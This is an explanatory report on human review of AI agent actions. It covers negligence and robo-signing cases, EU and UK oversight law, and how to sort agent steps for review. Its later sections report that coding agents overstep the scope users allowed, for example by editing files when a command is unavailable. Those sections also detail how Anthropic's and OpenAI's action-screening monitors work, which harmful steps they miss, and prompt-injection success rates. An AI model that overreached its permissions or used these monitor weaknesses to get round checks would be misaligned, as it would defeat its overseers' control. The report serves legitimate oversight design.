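The client can also argue that, regardless of the reviewer's conduct, the company was negligent in giving one person too much to do. Wagner illustrates this with an imaginary health insurer whose software flags claims for extra scrutiny. The written policy tells staff to review each flagged claim independently, but they have heavy caseloads, managers judge them on speed, and anyone who disagrees with the software has to write an explanation. A patient's treatment is delayed and their condition gets worse. Wagner would ask whether the delay was foreseeable and whether reliance on the software was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether any employee meant to deny care. He compares the software to staffing models and incentive schemes, which courts have long examined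 as the organisation's own conduct.

The same incentives would exist at the payments company if an approval took one click and a refusal took a written justification.

This claim has a weak point, which is causation. In an ordinary civil case the client must show that a properly run checkpoint would more likely than not have stopped this payment. Suppose the actual checkpoint catches a share a of harmful payments, and a proper one would catch everything the actual one does and more, for a total share g. Given that the payment got through, the chance that the proper checkpoint would have stopped it is

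(g − a) / (1 − a)

With *a* at 13.6% and *g* at 75%, the chance is 0.614/0.864, or about 71%, and the client succeeds. If even a well-run checkpoint would catch only 40%, the chance falls to about 31% and the client fails. The client needs a *g* above about 57% to succeed. A court would not decide on percentages alone and would also want evidence about this particular payment, such as whether a call to the supplier would have exposed the fraud.

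Evidence that people are bad at catching rare errors can help either side. If no level of staffing would have produced a good catch rate, the company can argue that overwork made no difference. But the client can reply that the company should have blocked payments to new accounts until somebody had confirmed them, instead of relying on a person to catch the errors.

### The robo-signing scandal

American mortgage companies provide the clearest example of signatures without review. In many US states, a lender must go to court to repossess a home, and it often proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by somebody who has checked the records. In 2010 the public learned that employees had been signing thousands of these without checking the records, a practice the press called robo-signing.

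Jeffrey Stephan signed documents for GMAC Mortgage. In sworn pretrial testimony, the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he said he handled about 400 documents a day, which is 72 seconds each over an eight-hour day. He also ran a second team. Fourteen staff prepared the documents and stamped his name on them, but did not verify the contents. He had trained for three days beside a colleague, with no written materials. He knew that judges relied on what he signed. The affidavit in the Maine case stated that he had the loan records under his custody and control, but he did not know how borrowers' payments were entered or checked for accuracy.

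Stephan testified that he compared the affidavits with the company's computer system. Legal Newsline's *Maine SC refuses to sanction GMAC in foreclosure case* reports that this meant checking the calculation of what the borrower owed, without reading the affidavit. The affidavit he signed claimed far more than he had done, and one limited to that calculation would have been much closer to the truth.

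ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* describes similar practices at other companies. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and relied on an outside contractor to vet the information. A Wells Fargo employee checked only the dates. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she lacked personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

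The practice came to light through one contested case. ABA Journal's *How 2 Pro Bono Lawyers Uncovered ‘Robo-Signer,’ Halting Foreclosures in 23 States* recounts that Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer working for free, noticed Stephan's signature on several documents while defending Nicolle Bradbury's home in Maine. Cox questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. According to Mother Jones' *Did GMAC Try to Bury Its Foreclosure Smoking Gun* (2010), he then posted the transcript to an email list of consumer lawyers, and a Florida lawyer's blog published it.

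International Business Times' *GMAC showed bad faith in Maine foreclosure* reports that Judge Keith Powers, in the ruling that followed, was particularly troubled that the practice was already known. Stephan had given similar testimony in Florida in December 2009, and in June 2010 he said that he had not changed how he worked since the previous August. Powers threw out the earlier judgment against Bradbury and, as ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs* reports, imposed a $27,000 penalty to cover the cost of Cox's work. He did not hold GMAC in contempt, and Maine's highest court left that decision in place. Justice Gorman recorded in that court's opinion that the foreclosure claim was dismissed without prejudice, so the lender could bring it again.

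The banks maintained that they had not wrongly taken anyone's home. Bank of America announced in October 2010 that it had reviewed its foreclosures and found no problems, but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. The HUD Office of Inspector General, which investigates for the federal housing department, complained that the bank had limited its access to employees and information. Testimony to the House Financial Services Committee about the regulators' own reviews described "a pattern of misconduct and negligence", in which the companies had put timeliness ahead of quality and workload monitoring, and their internal audits had missed specific weaknesses.

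HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* announced a settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers in February 2012. The Justice Department's *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court* lists $20 billion in relief for homeowners, $5 billion in cash, and penalties of up to $1 million for a breach and $5 million for some repeat breaches. The State of Connecticut's *Joint Federal-State Mortgage Servicing Settlement* lists the servicers' new duties. Whoever signs an affidavit must personally review the information and rely on competent evidence. The servicers must also keep enough trained staff to handle homeowners' requests for relief, oversee their outside firms and report to an independent monitor.

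The settlement is limited guidance for deployers because it was an agreement, so no court ruled on negligence. The signers also made sworn statements to judges, which is far more serious than clicking "approve". Many borrowers really had stopped paying, so an honest affidavit might have led to the same foreclosure, which would make it harder to prove causation in a negligence claim. The courts and regulators could act anyway, because they treated the false signature as a wrong in itself. A payments company is closest to the signers' position if its approval button carries a statement such as "I have verified the supplier's bank details". Anyone who then clicks it without checking makes a false statement, which the company may later show to its client or an auditor.

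### How much weight documented review deserves

Htin argues that a deployer should be negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits and training people for the system's failures. Tschider also sees a person in the loop who has no real power as a way to avoid examining an unsafe product, but she wants a statute to shift liability to the people outside the loop who design, test and govern the product. Under Htin's proposed rule, the £48,000 approval would count against the company if its reviewers had no real chance of noticing the fraud.

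Htin also gives documents considerable weight. He proposes that a developer's compliance with any widely recognised standard should be prima facie evidence of reasonable care, meaning that it is enough unless the other side rebuts it. He cites a Texas law that protects those who follow recognised risk-management frameworks. Part of his reason is that courts tend to assume after an accident that somebody skipped a precaution, so a company that followed a known process needs a way to show that it took care at the time.

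That concern is fair, but GMAC also had a process, with a signing officer, a team that prepared the documents and notaries who kept logs. If paperwork earns a presumption of care, a company can produce the paperwork without doing the review, as Stephan did with affidavits. The presumption would be safer if it depended on results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, because these are harder to produce without checking the work.

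*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* noted that courts have given little direct guidance on approvals of agents' actions. Wagner relies on cases about older software. From the late 1990s, many insurers used a program called Colossus to value injury claims, and described its figures as advice that staff could ignore. Litigants and regulators looked at whether staff could depart from the figures in practice, and Allstate settled with regulators in several states. Wagner, who has more than 25 years of experience in personal injury litigation, concludes that courts treat such software as part of the organisation's conduct. The Colossus cases are a reasonable guide to how a court might approach the payments agent, but they concerned insurers' handling of claims, so they do not decide the matter.

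### Records that help or hurt the payments company

The approval log is the obvious evidence, but it may do the company more harm than good. If one reviewer handled all 2,000 daily requests, anyone with the log could work out that each received 14.4 seconds on average, a fifth of the time Stephan had, and the four-second approval of the £48,000 transfer would look typical.

| Record | Would help the company | Would hurt the company |
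|---|---|---|
| Approval entry | Request open for six minutes, supplier's file opened | Approval after four seconds, among hundreds like it |
| Saved copy of the screen | Old and new account numbers side by side | Only the supplier's name and the amount |
| Notes of calls to suppliers | A call to the number already on file | A policy that requires calls, and no notes of any |
| Seeded test results | Misses followed by changes to the checkpoint | A low catch rate and no response |
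| Staffing records | More reviewers when the queue grew | An unanswered email from a reviewer asking for help |

Some of these records help the company against only one of the client's claims. A clear screen and a light workload are good evidence that the company ran the checkpoint properly. But if the reviewer approved the transfer in four seconds, the same records make the reviewer look careless, and the company is liable for the reviewer's carelessness. To defend against both claims, the company needs evidence of a careful check that failed for an understandable reason. For example, the reviewer might have phoned the supplier's number on file and been told the new account was correct, because the fraudster had taken over the line.

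Some lawyers may advise a company against running seeded tests, because a poor result is written proof of what it knew. But a court judges foreseeability by what a reasonable organisation would have anticipated, and Anthropic's published results make it harder to claim that nobody could have expected reviewers to miss things. Without tests, the company also has no results to show if its reviewers were in fact good.

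Poor record-keeping does not protect a signer either. Stephan kept no log of what he signed and could not remember signing the affidavit in Bradbury's case. Lawyers on his own side told him not to answer several questions about how the documents reached him. Cox still learned how many documents he signed each day, how long the training lasted and that the staff verified nothing, because Stephan could describe his ordinary working day. A payments reviewer could also describe an ordinary working day without a log.

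## What statutes and regulators require of the human reviewer

A court hearing a negligence claim decides after the loss whether a checkpoint was good enough, but some statutes and regulations set requirements in advance for the reviewer's abilities, the review itself or both. Most would not apply to the £48,000 transfer, because legislators were mainly thinking of people refused a loan, a job or medical treatment by a computer. They are still useful to a deployer because they contain the most exact wording available on how a real human decision differs from a rubber stamp.

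### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to be 5–15% of AI systems on the market. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The rest are stand-alone systems for uses listed in the Act, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

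The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The reviewer must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable reviewers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law had explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

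Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. Under the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may work for the same organisation and one may be the person operating the system. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exemption can cover police forces, the most obvious users of the technology.

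A second signature adds little if both signers are inattentive. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them would refuse about 25% of the requests (1 − 0.864²). In practice their mistakes would overlap, so the figure would be lower.

The deployer's main duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these words or set a minimum time per decision, and it lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff to carry out the provider's oversight measures. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI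 Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies asked to prove compliance tend to produce an organisation chart.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Its stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system on the market by the date that applies to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change.

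The Omnibus did not change the wording of the deployer's duty, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms from the consolidated text. However, it weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they must take measures to support that understanding.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

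Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has consented.

European data protection regulators said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a token human review does not exempt a decision from the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. Otherwise, any company could avoid those limits by hiring someone to click. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

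The best-known application is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023 against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software flagged the drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, the drivers argued that no meaningful human intervention had followed. Uber replied that two employees of its risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases under internal protocols. The court overturned the lower court's view and found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers at Fountain Court Chambers.

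Uber lost the point for lack of evidence. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that nobody spoke to the drivers, and that there were no examples or figures for conversations with drivers that had influenced the final decision. The same summary also describes the decisions as not solely automated, which contradicts the other accounts. The payments company could be in a similar position if it had a written procedure for phoning suppliers but no record of a call ever stopping a payment.

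The court ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that Uber later had to pay €584,000, at €4,000 a day, for disobeying that order. The ruling did not lead to a fine for poor review.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a lender refused that person credit. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise, and that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules would not prevent this. The judgment gives no threshold for "strongly",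 and it concerned a score passed from one company to another, so its effect on a reviewer and an agent inside the same company is uncertain.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if they inform the person and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, and ministers may issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

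### California, the physician laws and Singapore

California's privacy regulations contain the most practical definition. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people's finances, housing, education, work or health care, and companies already using it have until January 2027 to comply. Technology does not substantially replace human judgement if a person is involved who

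- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A California law of September 2026 deals separately with employers who fire workers by AI alone.

Several states have stricter rules for health insurers. In California, since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the recommendation of the clinician who requested the treatment. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation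 from any other source, which also rules out simply adopting a colleague's recommendation.

Singapore's 2026 framework is the only one of these texts written for AI agents, and it is voluntary. Besides setting out the degrees of human involvement described earlier, it advises deployers to train reviewers to recognise common failures and to audit regularly whether the oversight works. The advice to audit is unusual, because a deployer could follow most of the other rules without ever measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch.

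### The payments reviewer under each test

Suppose the reviewer who approved the £48,000 transfer has worked in accounts for years, has taken a course on the agent and is allowed to refuse any payment without giving a reason. The reviewer also handles all 2,000 requests a day and approved this one after four seconds without opening the supplier's record.

| Rule | What it requires of the human | Does it cover the transfer? | Would this approval pass? |
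|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority, support | No, because paying suppliers is not a listed use | Uncertain, since only "support" is in doubt |
| GDPR Article 22, as applied to Uber | Power to change the decision, and a real examination | No, because it decides nothing significant about an individual | No |
| GDPR Article 22, as applied to SCHUFA | An outcome that does not draw strongly on the machine | No, for the same reason | No |
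| UK rules of 2025 | Meaningful involvement | No, for the same reason | Probably not |
| California privacy regulations | Knowledge, analysis, authority | No, because it is not a listed type of decision | No, for lack of analysis |
| Physician-review laws | A qualified professional who considers the individual case | No | No |
| Singapore framework | Trained reviewers and regular audits | Yes, as voluntary guidance | Depends on whether the company audits |

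The AI Act's test is the easiest for this reviewer to meet because it mostly covers the person and the working conditions. An experienced employee with full authority has most of what Article 26 requires, even if they never read a request. A regulator could argue that someone with 14.4 seconds per decision lacks the necessary support, but no court has ruled on this. California's test also covers what the reviewer did with the particular request, so this reviewer would fail it for not opening the supplier record.

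A reviewer who compared the old and new account numbers and phoned the supplier would pass the tests that don't require a medical licence. The result would be least certain under SCHUFA, but the phone call provides evidence that didn't come from the agent, so the approval would not rest heavily on the agent's proposal.

Most of these laws don't cover the transfer because they protect individuals from harmful decisions about themselves. The risk in the payments queue is that a payment is wrongly approved, whereas Uber's drivers were harmed by automated decisions against them. Data protection law could still apply if the payments company refused a request. If the agent marked a self-employed supplier as a fraudster and the company stopped paying them, that could be a significant decision about an individual, and a reviewer who merely confirmed it would be in the same position as Uber's risk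 team.

Adding fraud screening would not make the AI Act relevant to the company, because the Act's entry on creditworthiness assessment excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The Act would become relevant if the company used the same agent to rank job applicants or assess individuals for credit. Even then, a British company would come under the Act only if it had some connection with the EU, such as people there using the system's output. IAPP advises companies to keep an approved note explaining why each system is or is not high-risk.

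Some of these tests determine whether the other rules apply at all. Under Article 22 and in California, a company that shows real human involvement avoids most of the restrictions on automated decisions. Similarly, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider classify its own system as not high-risk in some cases where the system only supports a human assessment, and that no authority checks this before the system goes on sale. The person who supposedly makes the decision may still follow the system's suggestion, and the duty to counter automation bias would not apply because it covers only high-risk systems.

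### Why the awareness duty is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier find that the Act puts the duty to address automation bias on the provider, which controls only some of its causes. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training, accountability for outcomes and screen design. The provider controls the design and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers have a matching duty anyway, because deciding what training and support are "necessary" requires considering a risk that Article 14 names. They call this reading possible and plausible, but it is not settled.

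Laux and Ruschemeier also expect providers to treat the duty as a notification requirement. A provider could add a sentence about automation bias to the manual and claim that reviewers can now remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If warnings have to work, evidence that reviewers were biased is also evidence that the provider or deployer failed.

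Proving the bias is harder, because awareness is a state of mind. One wrong approval is weak evidence, since unbiased reviewers also make mistakes and psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. A standard psychological test might help one day, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who would examine the reviewer's working conditions and the timestamps in the logs.

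Experts also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that women will be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If the system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the ratio is 75%, which is unfair by the provider's own measure. The deployer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can show that the reviewer was wrong to follow the system.

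This objection is much weaker for payments, because whether the account belonged to the supplier has a definite answer. A payments company can also run seeded tests to collect many decisions with known answers, so it need not rely on a single data point. A low catch rate would still not show that automation bias was the cause, because habituation and complacency produce the same misses. It would be better evidence of ineffective oversight than of unawareness.

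A duty aimed at automation bias may make reviewers too distrustful. A provider worried about liability could fill the screen with warnings that the system may be unreliable, and reviewers would then reject correct outputs. These errors would harm both the deployer and the people whose applications were wrongly refused. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for people's tendency to distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than a human. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may be deliberate, if legislators would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines take over decisions.

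They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. Ideally, somebody would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias before relying on it. They doubt that regulators will demand such tests for every high-risk system, because of the cost, so they suggest a cheaper checklist verified by psychologists. They acknowledge that industry may capture the standards process. Companies that want help sooner can use the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

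### Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, doubts that better drafting would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that they cannot. He concludes that the policies also do harm, because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and let the agency and its vendor blame that official when something goes wrong. Green also thinks that bans on "solely" automated decisions offer superficial protection, because an agency can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer.

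Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only if the public approved the justification through a democratic process. The payments company has no voters, but its board or clients could require the same evidence. The company would then have to show, before the agent made its first payment, that reviewers can catch altered bank accounts at 2,000 requests a day. Under the AI Act, if it applied, the company could appoint a qualified reviewer and let the agent start making payments before measuring the catch rate, and it might never measure it.

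Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) set out the case for mandating human review in *Better together?*. They accept that reviewers may rely too much on the system, lack time or know too little to challenge it, but think an extra safeguard is better than none, at least from a regulator's point of view. They also argue that people can bring empathy and context to a decision. Their example is a teacher who learns that a failing student has a learning disability, a mental health problem or difficulties at home, and changes how the student is assessed. These qualities matter less for supplier payments, though a clerk may have useful context, such as knowing that a supplier would never change banks by email.

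They also argue that an AI system cannot be liable, so oversight by named people allows the law to hold somebody answerable. Green objects to this feature. Their argument is a sound reason to have an answerable person, but it does not show that this person should be the reviewer, who usually has less control over the system than the manager who bought it or set the workload. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly meets its aims, and they criticise its division of duties between providers and deployers and its lack of rules on oversight by the organisation.

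AI governance specialists made a more modest defence of human oversight in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, saying that it is not meant to be a catch-all and depends on reviewers having enough knowledge, training and authority. Green's criticism is weaker if other safeguards support the reviewer, but it still applies in full where the reviewer's presence is the reason for removing those safeguards, as can happen under Article 22, in California and under the AI Act's self-classification rule.

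The Uber and SCHUFA judgments came after Green's article and are probably the best answer to his complaint about "solely". In both cases, judges refused to accept that a human's nominal role was enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, so the protection is less superficial than he feared. But the drivers had to sue and then appeal to get that result, after Uber had closed their accounts. A client of the payments company could not bring the same claim, because its loss came from a payment the reviewer approved, not from a decision about a person.

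## Choosing which steps go to a person

One person reviewing all 2,000 daily requests at the payments company would fail most of the legal tests for real involvement, and probably most seeded tests too. The company could hire more reviewers or send them fewer requests. AWS advises deployers to reserve human review for decisions where a person's judgement changes the outcome, but deployers have to identify those decisions themselves.

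### A procedure for sorting steps

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a checkpoint where software first blocks any step on a forbidden list, then lets through any step on an allowed list, and sends the rest to a person. Which list a step belongs on depends on whether it can be reversed and how much damage it could do.

Under this scheme, a person receives every step that nobody listed, including some that no person could judge. The payments company could add machine screening and a question about human judgement, then ask five questions about each type of step.

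1. Does the agent need to take this step at all? If it doesn't, and the step could do serious harm, forbid it.
2. Does the law require a person to decide? If so, send it to a reviewer, however small the sum. Cutting off a self-employed supplier as a suspected fraudster may be such a decision in the EU.
3. Can the company reverse the step cheaply before anyone suffers, and is the worst outcome small? If so, allow it and log it.
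4. Could a trained person with the right information tell a harmful request of this type from a harmless one? If so, and the possible harm is large, send it to a reviewer.
5. Could a machine tell them apart? If so, screen it by machine. If neither a person nor a machine could judge a step that might do great harm, redesign the step or forbid it.

| Step | Reversible? | Worst harm | Could a person judge it? | Treatment |
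|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes | Small | Yes, but with little benefit | Allow |
| Pay an invoice to an account the supplier has used for years | Rarely | Moderate | Only by repeating the match | Screen by machine |
| Change a supplier's bank details, or pay a new account | Details yes, payment rarely | Large | Yes, by phoning the supplier | Reviewer |
| Send client records to an unknown outside address | No | Large | No need to ask | Forbid |
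| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Yes | Very large | No need to ask | Forbid |

The change of bank details shows why the company can't sort each step in isolation. The edit looks harmless because anyone can reverse it in seconds, but the next payment goes to the fraudster. Huang and Zhou warn about actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. The two £24,000 transfers that avoid a £25,000 threshold are another example, and a rule that adds up all payments to one supplier over a week would catch them.

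Finer categories sort steps more accurately, but somebody has to maintain them. A standing approval saves that work for routine steps. As AWS points out, it also moves human judgement from each request to the moment somebody grants the approval. AWS would exclude high-risk steps from standing approvals or make reviewers reconfirm those approvals at intervals.

The fourth question is easy to answer too optimistically. Willison (2026) gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download program is malicious and steals data. A reviewer would see an ordinary command that fits the task, and Willison doesn't see how an automated check could stop it either.

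### How Anthropic's machine screening works

In March 2026, Anthropic published a detailed account of how it screens Claude Code's actions. Most steps never reach the screening model. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, because reading changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. Users can add rules that let other steps skip the screening, but Claude Code suspends any that it recognises as broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise go unscreened.

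A second AI model, called a classifier, checks all other steps, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and allows or blocks each one. It first answers only yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the step, the step goes ahead. If it blocks the step, it looks at the same material again and reasons through it before giving a final answer. This limits the slow, compute-heavy reasoning to the few steps that fail the quick check.

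The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a step, for instance by claiming that the user had agreed to it. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because that is where an attacker's instructions would appear. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases where the agent had overreached. When the classifier received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest harmful steps but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

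The drawback is that the classifier can't tell where a detail came from. In the payments case, it would receive the clerk's instruction to pay Friday's invoices and the agent's proposal to use a new account number. It should block the change, since the clerk never mentioned a new account. But it couldn't tell whether the number came from the supplier's letter or a fraudster's email, so a person would have to review genuine account changes too.

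In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless steps, and adding the reasoning stage cut that to 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also let through more harmful steps, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

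Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, and the Wilson interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also drew the 52 from sessions where an employee refused the step or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind for a machine to detect too.

### When the machine hands back to a person

When its classifier blocks a step, Claude Code normally returns the refusal to the agent rather than to a person, and tells the agent to find a safer method and not to work around the block. If the classifier refuses three steps in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is at the screen, the session ends.

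This limit matters because an agent that keeps trying has several chances to get a bad step through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that one would succeed before the third refusal would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts at the same goal would look alike, but a deployer handling payments might reasonably call in a person after the first refusal.

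By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending code or secrets outside the organisation. To take one of these actions, a user must leave the automatic mode or run the command personally. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a deployer can also write rules that force a prompt for particular tools in every mode. A company can therefore use machine screening for most steps and require a person to approve the rest.

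### OpenAI's automatic review and the outside tests

OpenAI released a similar check for Codex, its coding agent, in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed area with limited access to files and the network. A second agent reviews only the steps that would leave the sandbox. In their illustration from internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside, and the second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

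OpenAI made the opposite choice about what to show the checker. According to its documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives material including the results of the working agent's actions and its visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. In the payments case, the reviewing agent might notice that the email about the new account came from the wrong address, but the email could also deceive it. Codex interrupts the working agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can override one refused action, but the request goes through review again and may fail again.

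OpenAI's reviewing agent refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. This does not show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because the companies used different cases. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from a firm called Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each model. None succeeded against the three Claude models with screening on, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. With all checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap came from the agents themselves. OpenAI's review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and OpenAI has since released a new version.

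The worst results for Anthropic's screening come from an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and examined 253 actions that changed something. The system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because its allow rules let edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual command for a clean-up job was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files instead. Even among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

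| Test of Anthropic's screening | Who tested it | Harmful steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic, March 2026 | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks, after improvements to the classifier | Apollo Research, for Anthropic, August 2026 | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to testers | Anthropic, August 2026 | 11% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Anthropic, March 2026 | 17% |
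| Tasks with deliberately unclear limits | Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 81% |

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict the 17%, because the tasks were so different. The classifier has also changed since April. Still, the table gives reason not to apply any of these rates to supplier payments, which none of the tests covered. The finding about file edits does apply. If an agent can't use the payment tool but can write to the file that the bank collects each night, the company needs the same rule for the file as for the tool.

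### The payments queue after sorting

Suppose the company's rules send 100 of the 2,000 daily steps to a reviewer, and on an average day those 100 contain 3.6 of the four harmful steps. The other 1,900 contain 0.4, or one harmful step every two and a half days.

Harmful requests now make up 3.6% of the reviewer's queue instead of 0.2%. A reviewer who counts both kinds of mistake equally therefore needs evidence about 27 times as likely with a harmful request as with a harmless one (0.964/0.036) to refuse a request, instead of 499 times. The evidence must be something the sorting rules haven't already used. If every request in the queue involves a changed account, the change can't help the reviewer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but a phone call can.

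Sorting doesn't help if reviewers are no more careful with the shorter queue. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the number of harmful steps getting through would rise from 864 a year to about 878, because some would never reach a reviewer. If reviewers caught 75% of the harmful steps they received, about 325 a year would get through.

Machine screening of the other 1,900 steps would help a little more. At Anthropic's March error rates, it would stop 83% of the 0.4 harmful steps a day and block seven or eight harmless ones, reducing the yearly total from 325 to about 242. If it did as badly as in the test by Ji and colleagues, the total would be about 306. The higher figure may be more realistic, because harmful steps that the sorting rules miss probably look ordinary.

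Those 1,900 steps shouldn't go to a person, because reviewing them would prevent very little loss. If an average harmful payment costs £5,000 and reviewers catch 75%, each review in the sorted queue prevents an expected loss of £135 (0.036 × 0.75 × £5,000). Reviewing one of the 1,900 prevents an expected loss of about 79p.

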